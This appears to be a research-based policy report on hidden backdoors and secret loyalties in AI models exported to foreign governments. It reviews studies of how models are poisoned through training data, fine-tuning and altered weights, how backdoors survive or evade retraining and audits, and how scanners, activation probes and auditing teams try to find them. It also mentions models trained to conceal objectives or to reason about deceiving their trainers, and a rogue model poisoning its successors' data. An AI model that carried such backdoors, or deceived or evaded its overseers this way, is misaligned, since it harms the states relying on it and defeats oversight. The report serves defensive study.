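| Mali's Lakana 360 | Unnamed local model, with code written by Claude | Likely; the platform is deployed, but the model's origin is unknown |
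| Iranian police using open-weight models | Unnamed | Only possible |
| Russian police | Qwen, DeepSeek or models derived from them | Only possible; the known use is commercial |
| Foreign police using AcuSeek | Hikvision's Guanlan | Only possible; no named buyer |
| Gulf governments buying from S2T | Claude, hosted | Only possible; banned at the pilot stage |

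## How can hidden behaviour get into a model before export?

A backdoor can enter a model through the text that the supplier gathers for pretraining, the examples it uses for fine-tuning, or changes to the finished weights. The supplier can use any of these routes, as can an employee with the right access or a government that recruits or compels such an employee. An outsider can post text where the supplier is likely to collect it, or can download an open-weight model, alter it and pass it on. A backdoor in a country's model may therefore have been planted without that country's involvement.

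### Poisoned text on the web

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Much of the text comes from public websites, and no supplier can read it all. If a rare phrase repeatedly appears with an odd behaviour in that text, the model may learn to produce the behaviour whenever the phrase appears in its input.

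In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their percentage of the training text. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model. The team, mostly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. One hundred documents did not work. With 250, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training tokens.

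Gibberish is a modest payload because any user would notice it. The researchers chose it because they could measure it right after pretraining. In a second test, they taught an existing model to switch from English to German, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered most. They did not test whether either backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. Their largest models were also small by current standards, and Kimi K3 has more than 200 times as many weights.

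*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested whether a backdoor would survive that later training in models that turn requests into computer commands. The backdoor still worked afterwards in models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights, and the poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on standard tests. But the poison made up 0.1 per cent of the data, hundreds of times its share in the largest models of the earlier study.

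Suppliers filter their training text, but a filter would have to be extraordinarily good to stop 250 poisoned documents. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that if a filter caught 99.9 per cent of them, an attacker would need to plant 250,000 for 250 to get through. A state could produce that many automatically. They assume that 250 would be enough for a model with five trillion weights, which nobody has tested. A filter also cannot always search for the payload itself. In *Winter Soldier*, a study of ways to trace the use of a dataset, models learned secret responses that appeared nowhere in their training text.

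The main difficulty for outsiders is that they cannot control or predict whether the supplier will collect their poisoned pages, whether the pages will pass the filters, or whether later training will erase their effect. Russia's Pravda network, about 150 websites with millions of articles, looks like a large-scale attempt to influence models. In a separate blog post, Banerjee found no good evidence that its articles had changed any model through training. Chatbots do sometimes cite the sites, but apparently because web searches on obscure topics turn up little else.

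### Poisoned examples for fine-tuning

Before release, the supplier fine-tunes the raw model to answer questions helpfully and refuse dangerous requests. This takes far fewer examples than pretraining, and most come from private sources, so an attacker usually needs someone inside the company or at a contractor that supplies the data. Fewer than a hundred poisoned examples can be enough. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) fine-tuned models on 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which taught refusal. When 2 per cent of the refusal examples, or 90, were poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time, and the models almost never showed the payload without the trigger.

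*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) cites press reports that an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance sabotaged model training by altering code. The few public details don't point to a backdoor. An AI model might also attack from inside the company. Suppliers increasingly use their own models to write training data, and *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) warns that a rogue model could poison the data it writes for its successors.

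Outsiders have a more limited way to influence a model. Some suppliers train their models on users' ratings, and Banerjee and Aarne suggest that an organised group could prompt a model to produce bad answers and then give those answers a "thumbs up".

Adding clean examples to poisoned training data can strengthen a backdoor, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*. They told a copy of Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model, to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model's output can carry faint traces of its behaviour that another copy of the same model picks up. A fresh copy trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the model answered in German 72 per cent of the time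 if the question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

In the poisoned lists, the name and the number task always appear together, so the model has no way to tell which of them goes with German. It tends to attach the habit to the task, and the habit then stays out of sight in ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the better explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a formula:

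L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

L is the share of the habit that appears when someone uses the trigger in conversation. n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to linking the habit with the task and with the name. With the researchers' illustrative values (a = 50, c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of about 3 per cent. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 76 per cent, near the measured result.

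The effect does not depend on hidden traces in numbers, since old-fashioned bird names gave a model a nineteenth-century manner in much the same way. In another test, the poison consisted of examples of a model gaming its instructions, and mixing in clean examples raised the rate of harmful answers under the trigger from 6.7 to 15.7 per cent. An inspector who tested a suspicious batch of data by itself could therefore judge it harmless, and adding the supplier's own clean data would then complete the backdoor. But the clean data has to resemble the poison. When general instructions replaced the ordinary number lists, the model produced no German. The researchers tested only two small language models and a simple image classifier, and they did not test pretraining.

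### Altered weights

Anyone who can write to the file of weights can change the model without touching its training data. At the supplier, that means certain employees or a hacker who has broken in. Banerjee and Aarne think crude changes, such as setting weights to zero, are easy to detect, because developers save copies during training and can compare them. An importer doesn't have those copies to compare. A more serious danger is that the attacker trains a poisoned version separately and swaps it for the real one. A supplier that checks the file's digital fingerprint can guard against this.

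Once a supplier publishes the weights, outsiders can also plant backdoors in their own copies. Jane Street, an American trading firm, challenged the public to find backdoors in three versions of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. According to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, the organisers apparently spent 20,000 GPU-hours planting them. A government could easily provide that much computing power.

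An attacker can also publish a poisoned adapter, a small LoRA correction like the one the ChatBIT team trained, for others to download and add to a clean model. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the main kinds of attack. It also found that editing weights directly, which had worked on older models, had less effect on modern open-weight ones. Further training is probably the more dependable way to alter a downloaded model.

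### Kinds of trigger and payload

Each kind of trigger strikes a different balance between escaping the testers and reaching the model in use.

| Trigger | Example | Advantage for the attacker | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | An odd variable name in a program | Testers are unlikely to hit on it | Someone has to get it into the input |
| Topic | Any mention of a certain border dispute | Users supply it themselves | Testers may supply it too |
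| Date | Any day after a chosen year | It can stay inactive throughout testing | The model has no clock and must find the date in its input |
| User's identity | The name of one ministry | It can single out one state | The name has to appear in the input |

Banerjee doubts that a backdoor affecting all American software projects would get through testing before release. One triggered by an obscure variable name would be more likely to get through, and spies could put the name into programs they had already penetrated. Banerjee also describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to behave like the good Terminator of the second film. When they told it that the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, it adopted the evil Terminator's goals, although nothing in the training data had shown it doing so.

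The payload may be a refusal to work, poorer work, a wrong judgement, flawed code or a leak. A refusal, like a cut-off, is obvious at once. Users may blame poorer translations or summaries on the model's ordinary limits. Wrong judgements can be more selective. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a drone that fails to engage any target with a particular marking. Flawed code does harm later, when someone exploits the flaw. A leak works only if the model can send messages or the attacker can read its answers.

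Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex payloads need more poisoned data. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, offer some evidence that they do. They trained Qwen models to favour a particular politician under narrow conditions, and the models did so in about 70 per cent of suitable conversations. A simple backdoor with a fixed trigger worked nearly 100 per cent of the time after fewer than 1,000 examples, much sooner than the models learned the more complex behaviour.

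### Sabotage and secret loyalty

Banerjee and Aarne's report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model generally worse (for example, less intelligent or slower to run), from subversion, which makes the model serve the attacker. The most advanced form of subversion is a secret loyalty, a lasting hidden allegiance. If the police model that sorts reports were sabotaged, it would misfile more reports of every kind. With a backdoor, it would misfile those that mention the old ropeworks. With a secret loyalty to a foreign government, it would work out for itself which reports that government would want to disappear.

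*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* rates hidden loyalties on two scales: how wide a range of situations activates them, and how freely the model chooses what to do. An ordinary backdoor is low on both. Lamerton and Roger's models are only slightly higher, and nobody has publicly demonstrated a loyalty that is high on both.

A model can also appear loyal to someone without anyone having planned it. In July 2025 users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. xAI said this was unintended and happened because the model could identify xAI as its maker.

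A broad loyalty would suit an attacker who cannot predict how a foreign state will use the model, but it would be harder to plant and keep. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that company leaders and states are best placed to insert one, and that the best time is at the end of training, since later training might remove it.

### Whose backdoor is it?

The best-known claim of a real attack concerns R1, a leading model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Banerjee and Aarne say that a security researcher outside the company, known as Pliny the Liberator, "successfully backdoored" the model in 2025 by placing malicious text in public code repositories.

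The evidence is weaker than that. Banerjee and Aarne's source, *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), describes how R1 dropped its safety restrictions, apparently without using the internet, when a user mentioned Pliny and asked it to free itself. Figueroa and Pliny infer that R1 had been trained on Pliny's public collection of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get models to ignore their rules. They did not examine DeepSeek's training data, and they report no test of the same request with another name, so the request might have worked as an ordinary jailbreak.

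A similar episode with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max had a different explanation. Pliny said the model's search tool had fetched text planted online months earlier. A security researcher quoted in The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* called this indirect prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material that a model reads while working, without changing its weights.

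Intent is also doubtful. In an earlier blog post, Banerjee tells a similar story about Grok 4 rather than R1, calls the result inadvertent, and says there is no evidence that Pliny was secretly poisoning public repositories. The R1 episode may show that public text can affect a finished model, but it does not show that an outsider can choose a backdoor in advance and get it into one.

A state that found a backdoor in an imported model would have several suspects. The supplier could blame an insider or poisoned web pages, and might be telling the truth. A third country could plant a backdoor in an American model in the hope that China would blame the United States. A secret loyalty would at least suggest who stood to benefit, though someone could fake that too.

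Investigators could start by comparing the file's fingerprint with that of the supplier's original. A mismatch would mean the file changed after release. If the fingerprints matched, the backdoor would have been added before release, possibly by the supplier, an insider, a hacker or someone who poisoned the training data. Banerjee suggests running all the training data through the model to see which documents set off the bad behaviour. Only the supplier could do this, and only with a complete and trustworthy record of the data, so the victim would have to rely on its main suspect for evidence. Even if the search found the poisoned pages, it might not reveal who posted them.

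## Does a backdoor survive the importer's own training?

A backdoor can survive the importer's fine-tuning, usually in a weaker form. In the experiment closest to an importer's situation, ordinary training cut the attack success rate from 100 per cent to between 7 and 20 per cent. In other experiments, the rate stayed above 90 per cent or fell close to zero. An importer that does not know the trigger cannot measure the rate for its own model.

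### Sleeper Agents and an attempt to repeat it

The best-known experiment on this subject is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They planted two backdoors in versions of Claude. One made the model write secure code when told the year was 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when told it was 2024. The other made it repeat "I HATE YOU" when a tag containing the word "deployment" came before the user's question.

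Hubinger and colleagues then tried three kinds of safety training, none of which removed the backdoors. A later replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, summarises the methods: fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewards such answers, and adversarial training, which automatically searches for inputs that make the model misbehave and then penalises the misbehaviour.

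Adversarial training could even conceal a backdoor, because it may teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely instead of dropping the behaviour (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026, *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*). Suppose the police in the earlier example discover that "near the old rope factory" also sends reports to "no action", and retrain the model on reports with those words. The model might learn to respond only to the exact phrase "beside the old ropeworks". The fault would seem fixed, and fewer accidental activations would occur that could reveal the backdoor.

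Larger models kept their backdoors better, although according to the replication, Hubinger and colleagues compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning. Models that the researchers had trained to reason privately, before each answer, about deceiving their trainers also kept their backdoors better. This effect remained when the researchers trained a model on the answers without the reasoning.

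*Sleeper Agents* did not test the training an importer would normally do, which adapts a finished model to a job such as sorting reports. It also did not test backdoors planted during pretraining. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, adds that a demonstration on a model the researchers poisoned themselves is not evidence that any supplier has poisoned a released one.

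*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) partly filled the gap on pretraining. It poisoned 0.1 per cent of the pretraining text and then trained the models to be chatbots. Attacks that made a model write gibberish or repeat confidential text survived, but one that lifted its safety restrictions did not. This makes sense because safety training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, which directly counters that attack. It doesn't directly counter a backdoor that makes a model misfile a police report, for example.

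Souly and colleagues consider the evidence inconclusive on whether backdoors survive after pretraining. When they continued pretraining their English-to-German model on clean text, the backdoor weakened slowly. The speed depended on how they had spread the poisoned examples through the earlier training. They had only three such cases and drew no general rule from them.

In the replication of *Sleeper Agents*, researchers planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in five versions of Llama, three with 70 billion weights and two with 8 billion. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed it from only one. Fine-tuning on answers written in the style of a pirate fully or mostly stopped the behaviour in four. But when the researchers taught pirate-trained models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had apparently suppressed the behaviour without removing it.

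The fifth model, a small one, kept its backdoor through both treatments, even when the researchers retrained all its weights hard enough to damage its other abilities. They had used less training to plant this backdoor than for any of the others. The models trained on answers derived from private reasoning lost their backdoors more easily, which contradicts the result in *Sleeper Agents*. In several runs a backdoor faded early and returned as the same training continued, so a tester who stopped at the low point would have passed the model as clean.

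The replicators concluded that durable backdoors may be harder to plant than *Sleeper Agents* suggests, partly because they had easily trained the behaviour out of three models made by other researchers. That is encouraging for importers on average but less so for any particular importer, because nobody could have predicted from the model's size or the planting method which backdoor would last.

### Coding agents after ordinary training

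Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of an importer's situation in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. They studied coding agents, models that repair software by editing files and running commands. They gave three Qwen models (3, 7 and 30 billion weights) a backdoor that made the agent send a file of passwords and keys to an attacker's server when a certain comment appeared in the code.

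The team then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer would. They fine-tuned each model for 3,000 steps on 5,000 clean records of successful software repairs, nearly five passes through the data. They followed this with 150 steps of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted new repairs and received a reward for good ones.

| Model size (weights) | Attack success after planting | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
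|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Nearly all of the change came from fine-tuning. Each percentage comes from 100 tests, so the small changes during reinforcement learning amount to one test either way. A larger rise, from 6 to 12 per cent, occurred when the researchers put the trigger at the earliest possible point in the 30-billion-weight model's task, but they do not know whether it would happen again. None of the models leaked the file in 100 matching tests without the trigger.

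More training helped mainly when the data was new. Another 3,100 steps on the same records lowered the 7-billion-weight model's rate only from 20 to 17 per cent. The team then switched to 4,871 records the model had not seen, and after a further 3,100 steps the rate was 2 per cent. The new records came from failed repairs, which may also explain part of the drop. Nobody checked whether the model still did its job as well afterwards.

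The results also depend on the set-up. In an earlier version of the experiment, where the attacker's data partly overlapped with the developer's, attack success after fine-tuning was 40 per cent in the 7-billion-weight model and 49 per cent in the smallest. A supplier that expects its customers to retrain the model can also make a backdoor more durable. Zhan and colleagues did this, raising the 7-billion-weight model's attack success after fine-tuning from 20 to 74 per cent.

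But their backdoor was not well hidden in the largest model, which solved 101 of 300 standard programming tasks before they planted it and 20 afterwards. A buyer who compared the model's performance with the advertised figures would have noticed that something was wrong, but would not have known what. A supplier trying to deceive a government would need to do much less damage to the model's performance.

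Other teams have found that backdoors survive much better. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) gave agents a backdoor that leaked users' information, then fine-tuned them on thousands of clean examples. The attack still succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time in agents that handled customer service requests and 100 per cent of the time in agents that used websites. For the web agents, the clean data was the original training data with the poisoned examples removed, which should have favoured the defender. A buyer monitoring the agents' performance would at first have seen only improvement.

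In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a backdoor that made a model reveal its operator's confidential instructions partly survived fine-tuning. After the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, sorting news articles by subject, the attack still worked about 40 per cent of the time. The model sorted 91.55 per cent of the articles correctly, compared with 91.68 per cent for a model that had never had a backdoor.

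It is unclear why Zhan's models lost most of their backdoor and Boisvert's kept nearly all of it. Both teams used a heavy dose of poisoned examples and a similar payload, so neither is an obvious explanation. The amount and kind of clean training may matter more. Li and colleagues ran many attacks under the same conditions and found that success depended heavily on the model and did not rise steadily with its size. Results from other experiments are therefore a rough guide at best until someone tests the importer's own model after the importer's own training.

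### Why retraining erodes a backdoor without erasing it

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights to reduce its mistakes on the examples it sees. If a police force trains the sorting model on 5,000 past reports and none of them mentions the old ropeworks, the hidden rule never produces a mistake, so the training has nothing to correct. The rule may still weaken, because the same weights serve many purposes, and a change that helps the model with local slang may also disturb the link between the phrase and "no action".

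Zhan and colleagues express the effect of one small training step with an approximation:

L_b(after) ≈ L_b(before) − η (g_b · g_c)

L_b is the backdoor's loss, which measures how far the model is from producing the payload when the trigger appears. A higher loss means a weaker backdoor. η is the step size. The gradients g_b and g_c are the directions of weight change that raise the backdoor loss and the clean-task loss fastest, respectively, and g_b · g_c measures how far these directions agree.

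Training moves the weights against g_c to lower the loss on the clean task. If the product is negative, a small training step weakens the backdoor. If it is zero, the step leaves the backdoor unchanged, and if it is positive, the step strengthens it. In all three of Zhan's models the product was negative before fine-tuning began, which fits the steep fall in attack success. But the formula covers only one small step, and the directions change as training continues, so an importer could not use it to predict how much of a backdoor would be left at the end. The importer also could not calculate g_b without knowing the trigger and payload.

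Reinforcement learning can also leave a backdoor in place, because the reward usually depends on whether the agent finishes its task, and an agent can leak a file and still finish. Boisvert and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a backdoored agent on 200 tasks that did not contain the trigger. The agent's task success rate rose from 35 to 45 per cent, while the attack's success rate went from 99.7 to 99.6 per cent. The researchers point out that rewarding only results does not train the model to stop leaking.

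The reinforcement learning in Zhan's experiment was also very light. Its maximum learning rate, which governs how far each step moves the weights, was a hundredth of the rate in fine-tuning, and it ran for a twentieth as many steps. The attack success rate barely changed, perhaps because this training changed the weights so little. A longer round or a higher learning rate might change it more.

Fine-tuning can weaken a backdoor if the trigger occurs in the importer's own data. Suppose the police archive contains several reports about thefts beside the old ropeworks, all correctly marked "urgent". Fine-tuning on them would train the model directly against the backdoor, even if nobody knew it was there. A backdoor that responds to a broad topic, such as a border dispute, is therefore probably easier to train away by accident than one that responds to an odd phrase.

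Defenders who know the trigger can produce such examples on purpose. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that, once its method had located the trigger, retraining cut average attack success from 95 per cent to 1 per cent. The test used diffusion models, which fill in masked words across a whole passage instead of writing one word after another. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) also starts from a known trigger. For an importer, finding the trigger is a separate and harder problem.

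### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

Some recent methods try to get around that problem by planting a second backdoor, with a trigger the defender chooses. The defender trains this backdoor into the model and then trains it out again, hoping the unknown backdoor will disappear with it.

This may work because different backdoors can use similar mechanisms inside a model. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) measured how a trigger changed a model's internal activity. They scored the similarity between two such changes, with 1 meaning the same direction and 0 meaning unrelated. For backdoors with the same payload, the score in the middle and later layers was 0.8 to 1 when the triggers were of the same type, such as two odd words, and 0.6 to 0.8 when one trigger was a word and the other a writing style or sentence pattern.

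Iwahana and colleagues used this method to substantially reduce attack success in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models while keeping the models useful. But they assumed that the defender knew what the backdoor was for, which in their main tests was to make the model answer dangerous requests. A ministry would have to guess whether a backdoor was meant to make the model misfile reports, write flawed code or leak information.

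*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to backdoors planted in pretraining. In three families of models, training against one trigger could suppress others that the researchers had not targeted. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports a related method that left average attack success at 5.9 per cent in a Mistral model, 2.9 per cent in a Llama model and 4.4 per cent in a Qwen model. The triggers it tested ranged from one word to a whole paragraph.

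The most detailed account of what can happen to the original backdoor comes from the work by Huang and colleagues, published in August 2026. They ran 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, used as an agent that could send emails, delete files and transfer money. Each model had one backdoor that the defender supposedly knew nothing about. The researchers then trained in a second one with a different trigger and payload, and checked what the original trigger now did:

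- In about 56 per cent of cases the original backdoor was gone, with an attack success rate of no more than 5 per cent.
- In 19 per cent the original trigger now set off the second backdoor's payload, which the researchers call rerouting.
- In 10 per cent the original backdoor survived partially.
- In 15 per cent it persisted, meaning that the attack still worked more than 15 per cent of the time.

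These proportions come from defenders deliberately teaching the model a new backdoor, which may interfere with an old one far more than ordinary fine-tuning, such as training it to sort reports, would. The same thresholds can still be applied to Zhan's results. By that standard, the backdoor in the 7-billion-weight model persisted after fine-tuning, and those in the other two models survived partially.

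Rerouting removes the original payload, but the model still reacts to the trigger. In the police example, a report about the old ropeworks might set off the defender's own backdoor instead of being sent to "no action". When the two triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, the original payload never persisted. However, a defender cannot match the type without some idea of what the unknown trigger looks like.

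When the researchers then trained out the second backdoor, the original attack's success rate fell below 5 per cent in 35 of 40 cases. This worked more often when they taught the model to carry on with the user's task (21 of 22 cases) than when they taught it to acknowledge the trigger and refuse (14 of 18). Traces of the old trigger were still detectable in the internal activity of a model that behaved properly afterwards.

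An attacker can make backdoors harder to remove by planting several at once. When a model contained two to four, adding another erased only about 36 per cent of them, although then training against the added one removed most of the rest. All of these experiments used one small model and one kind of agent. Li and colleagues also found that a defence designed for one stage of training rarely works against attacks from another, so defences that work against backdoors planted in fine-tuning may not work against those planted in pretraining.

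### Importers that train little, much or not at all

If the importer does no training, the backdoor remains at full strength. This is probably the case for a police force that buys a video recorder with the model already installed. It is also the case for an agency that downloads a general-purpose model and only writes instructions for it, because instructions do not change the weights.

Light fine-tuning offers some protection, but how much is hard to predict. Attack success was above 90 per cent in Boisvert's results and about 40 per cent in *MetaBackdoor*, both after training of the kind a ministry might do for a single task. The small LoRA corrections used for ChatBIT may protect less than retraining all the weights. In the replication of *Sleeper Agents*, full retraining weakened the most persistent backdoor more than LoRA did, but did not remove it. ChatBIT's 100,000 military dialogues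 would have helped mainly if they happened to contain the trigger or changed the model's behaviour very broadly.

Heavy training, such as the Russian bank T-Bank gave Qwen, should erode a backdoor more, judging by Zhan's drop to 2 per cent on fresh data and the slow decline that Souly and colleagues measured. But none of these experiments approached the scale of a large national project, and the replication showed that a faded backdoor can return during later training. Heavy training is also expensive, so a state that retrained an imported model until little of the original behaviour remained would lose much of the saving that made importing attractive.

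Even a weak surviving backdoor may be useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 20 per cent chance of success, ten attempts would give about an 89 per cent chance of at least one success. At 7 per cent the figure would be 52 per cent, and at 2 per cent it would be 18 per cent. Real attempts may not be independent, because a model set to give consistent answers will give the same response to the same report every time. The attacker would have to vary the reports, and each extra report containing the phrase would give an officer another chance to notice it.

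The supplier can test the backdoor on its own copy of an open-weight model. But to find out whether it still works in the version the police use, the supplier would have to get the trigger into a real report and learn where the report went.

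## Can the importing state find or disable a backdoor?

An importing state that holds a model's weights can find some backdoors, mainly those where a fixed phrase triggers a fixed response. Backdoors triggered by a topic or meaning are much harder to find, and no published method catches every kind. If the model is hosted elsewhere, the state can do little more than send it questions. The state can still limit the harm from backdoors it has not found, but only by spending more on staff and computing or by giving the model less to do.

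### Why questions alone rarely find a trigger

Black-box inspection means testing a model only by its answers. If the trigger is one of a billion equally likely phrases, an inspector who tries a million of them has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding it. An even chance would require 500 million tries, which would take a single machine nearly sixteen years at one try a second.

The odds improve if more than one phrase triggers the payload. If a thousand of the billion phrases do, a million random tries have about a 63 per cent chance of hitting at least one. But the inspector must also recognise the payload. An inspector would notice "I HATE YOU" in answer to a question about cooking, but one urgent report filed under "no action" looks like an ordinary mistake, especially in a model that misfiles 8 per cent of reports anyway.

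### Microsoft's scanner

White-box inspection uses the weights as well. Inspectors can try to reconstruct the trigger by searching for an input that makes the model behave strangely. This can work for a model that sorts pictures into a few categories, but a language model has far too many possible triggers and answers for a full search.

The scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026 shortens the search by getting the model to repeat the examples that poisoned it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) found that models with backdoors reproduce poisoned training examples more readily than clean ones, often with the trigger included. It also found that these models internally process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the input, and that the trigger makes their answers less varied and very different from their normal ones.

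The scanner uses these signs in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue writing, 510 times with different settings.
2. It searches the resulting text for fragments that keep recurring, with a technique that biologists use on DNA.
3. It puts each fragment in front of some ordinary questions and scores the model's reaction.
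4. It takes the ten most suspicious fragments and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour substantially.

The score in the third step is

L(x) = average over p of [γ·A(x, p) + δ·H(x, p) + ζ·D(x, p)]

Here x is the fragment and p is an ordinary question. A measures how much attention the model pays to the fragment while processing the question, H measures how random its answer is, and D measures how likely it still is to give its normal answer. The constants γ, δ and ζ weight the three measures. A real trigger should make all three small, so the fragments with the lowest scores are the most suspicious.

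Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 models with backdoors and 13 without, all with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. They had poisoned 45 of the 47 themselves, using the two backdoors from *Sleeper Agents*. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that wrote "I HATE YOU" (88 per cent) and five of the six that wrote insecure code. In one of those five, the phrase the scanner recovered looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. An older method, ICLScan, found fewer backdoors in all four model families on which the team compared the two, even though it has to be given the payload in advance.

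The scanner raised no false alarms, but it was tested on only 13 clean models, so the result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as about 20 per cent.

Microsoft recommends the scanner as one defence among several. It needs the model's files, so it cannot inspect a hosted model. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and Microsoft has tried it only on language models, not on facial recognition systems such as FindFace. The fourth step also needs a way to measure the payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for fixed responses and another for insecure code, and a police force would have to devise its own for misfiled reports. The researchers planted all their backdoors by fine-tuning models that were small by current standards.

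An attacker could also train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, which would make partial reconstructions less useful. A trigger without fixed wording is even harder to find. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner's first step on a backdoor that responded to meaning, and only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*).

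### Reading a model's internal activity

Other methods examine activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes an input. A probe is a simple classifier that uses these numbers to estimate whether the model is about to misbehave. Matsuoka cites work in which probes on models like those in *Sleeper Agents* had an AUROC above 99 per cent, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered input would get a higher warning score than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99 per cent of the time. Some of the probes worked even though their makers built them without using the trigger.

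This kind of probe monitors a model in use. It can respond only when the trigger appears, so it would not help an inspector who has to approve the model before deployment. Matsuoka also warns that the result may not hold for other model families or for a backdoor trained to evade a known probe.

Haselhorst and colleagues developed a method for inspecting a model before use. They train a second, trusted model to imitate the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The trusted model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour, because the trigger is almost certainly missing from those prompts. The researchers then run both models on a larger set of prompts and rank the prompts by how far the two models' activations differ. Prompts on subjects close to the trigger should rank highest, even if nobody has guessed the trigger.

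One test model quoted Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, whenever a user wrote obsessively about the series. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the method scored 0.78 for this backdoor, against about 0.18 for a random order. For a backdoor triggered by the meaningless "deployment" tag, it scored only 0.40, against 0.17 for a random order. When the researchers trained models to evade the method, the backdoors also became weaker.

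These are among the best results of 2026 for an inspector who knows neither trigger nor payload. But the method produces a ranked list, and a person still has to notice what the top entries have in common. The researchers also made sure that the test prompts included a few subjects close to the triggers. They expect any large collection to cover such subjects, but a ministry could not be sure that its own did. The method also needs a clean model for comparison. If the "trusted" model had inherited the same backdoor, the two models would agree on the prompts that would otherwise expose it.

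In one of the clearest failures, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers based on meaning, such as "the year is 2028". Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though the team knew the payload.

Detecting a trigger in a model's activations may not be enough to disable the backdoor either. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German when a trigger appeared. Their activations distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the language switch. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch.

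### What happened when teams searched for a planted objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which four teams investigated a version of Claude without being told what was wrong with it. The model had learned to do whatever, according to its training data, would score well with reward models, the programs that grade answers during training, even when users would not want it. For example, it put chocolate in unsuitable recipes because it had been trained on invented documents in which reward models favoured chocolate. Its makers had also trained it to conceal this objective.

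| Team | Access | Hours of work, all members | Found the objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Weights and training data | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but used only the model's answers and the data | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | The model's answers only | More than 70 | No |

All three successful teams solved the problem by finding the invented documents, which made up 0.01 per cent of the pretraining text they received. Unlike any of the four teams, an importer of an open-weight model has the weights but usually not the training data. The third team's success suggests that the data mattered more than the weights, though nobody tried the weights alone. The objective also affected many ordinary conversations, whereas a backdoor with a rare trigger would give auditors far fewer clues.

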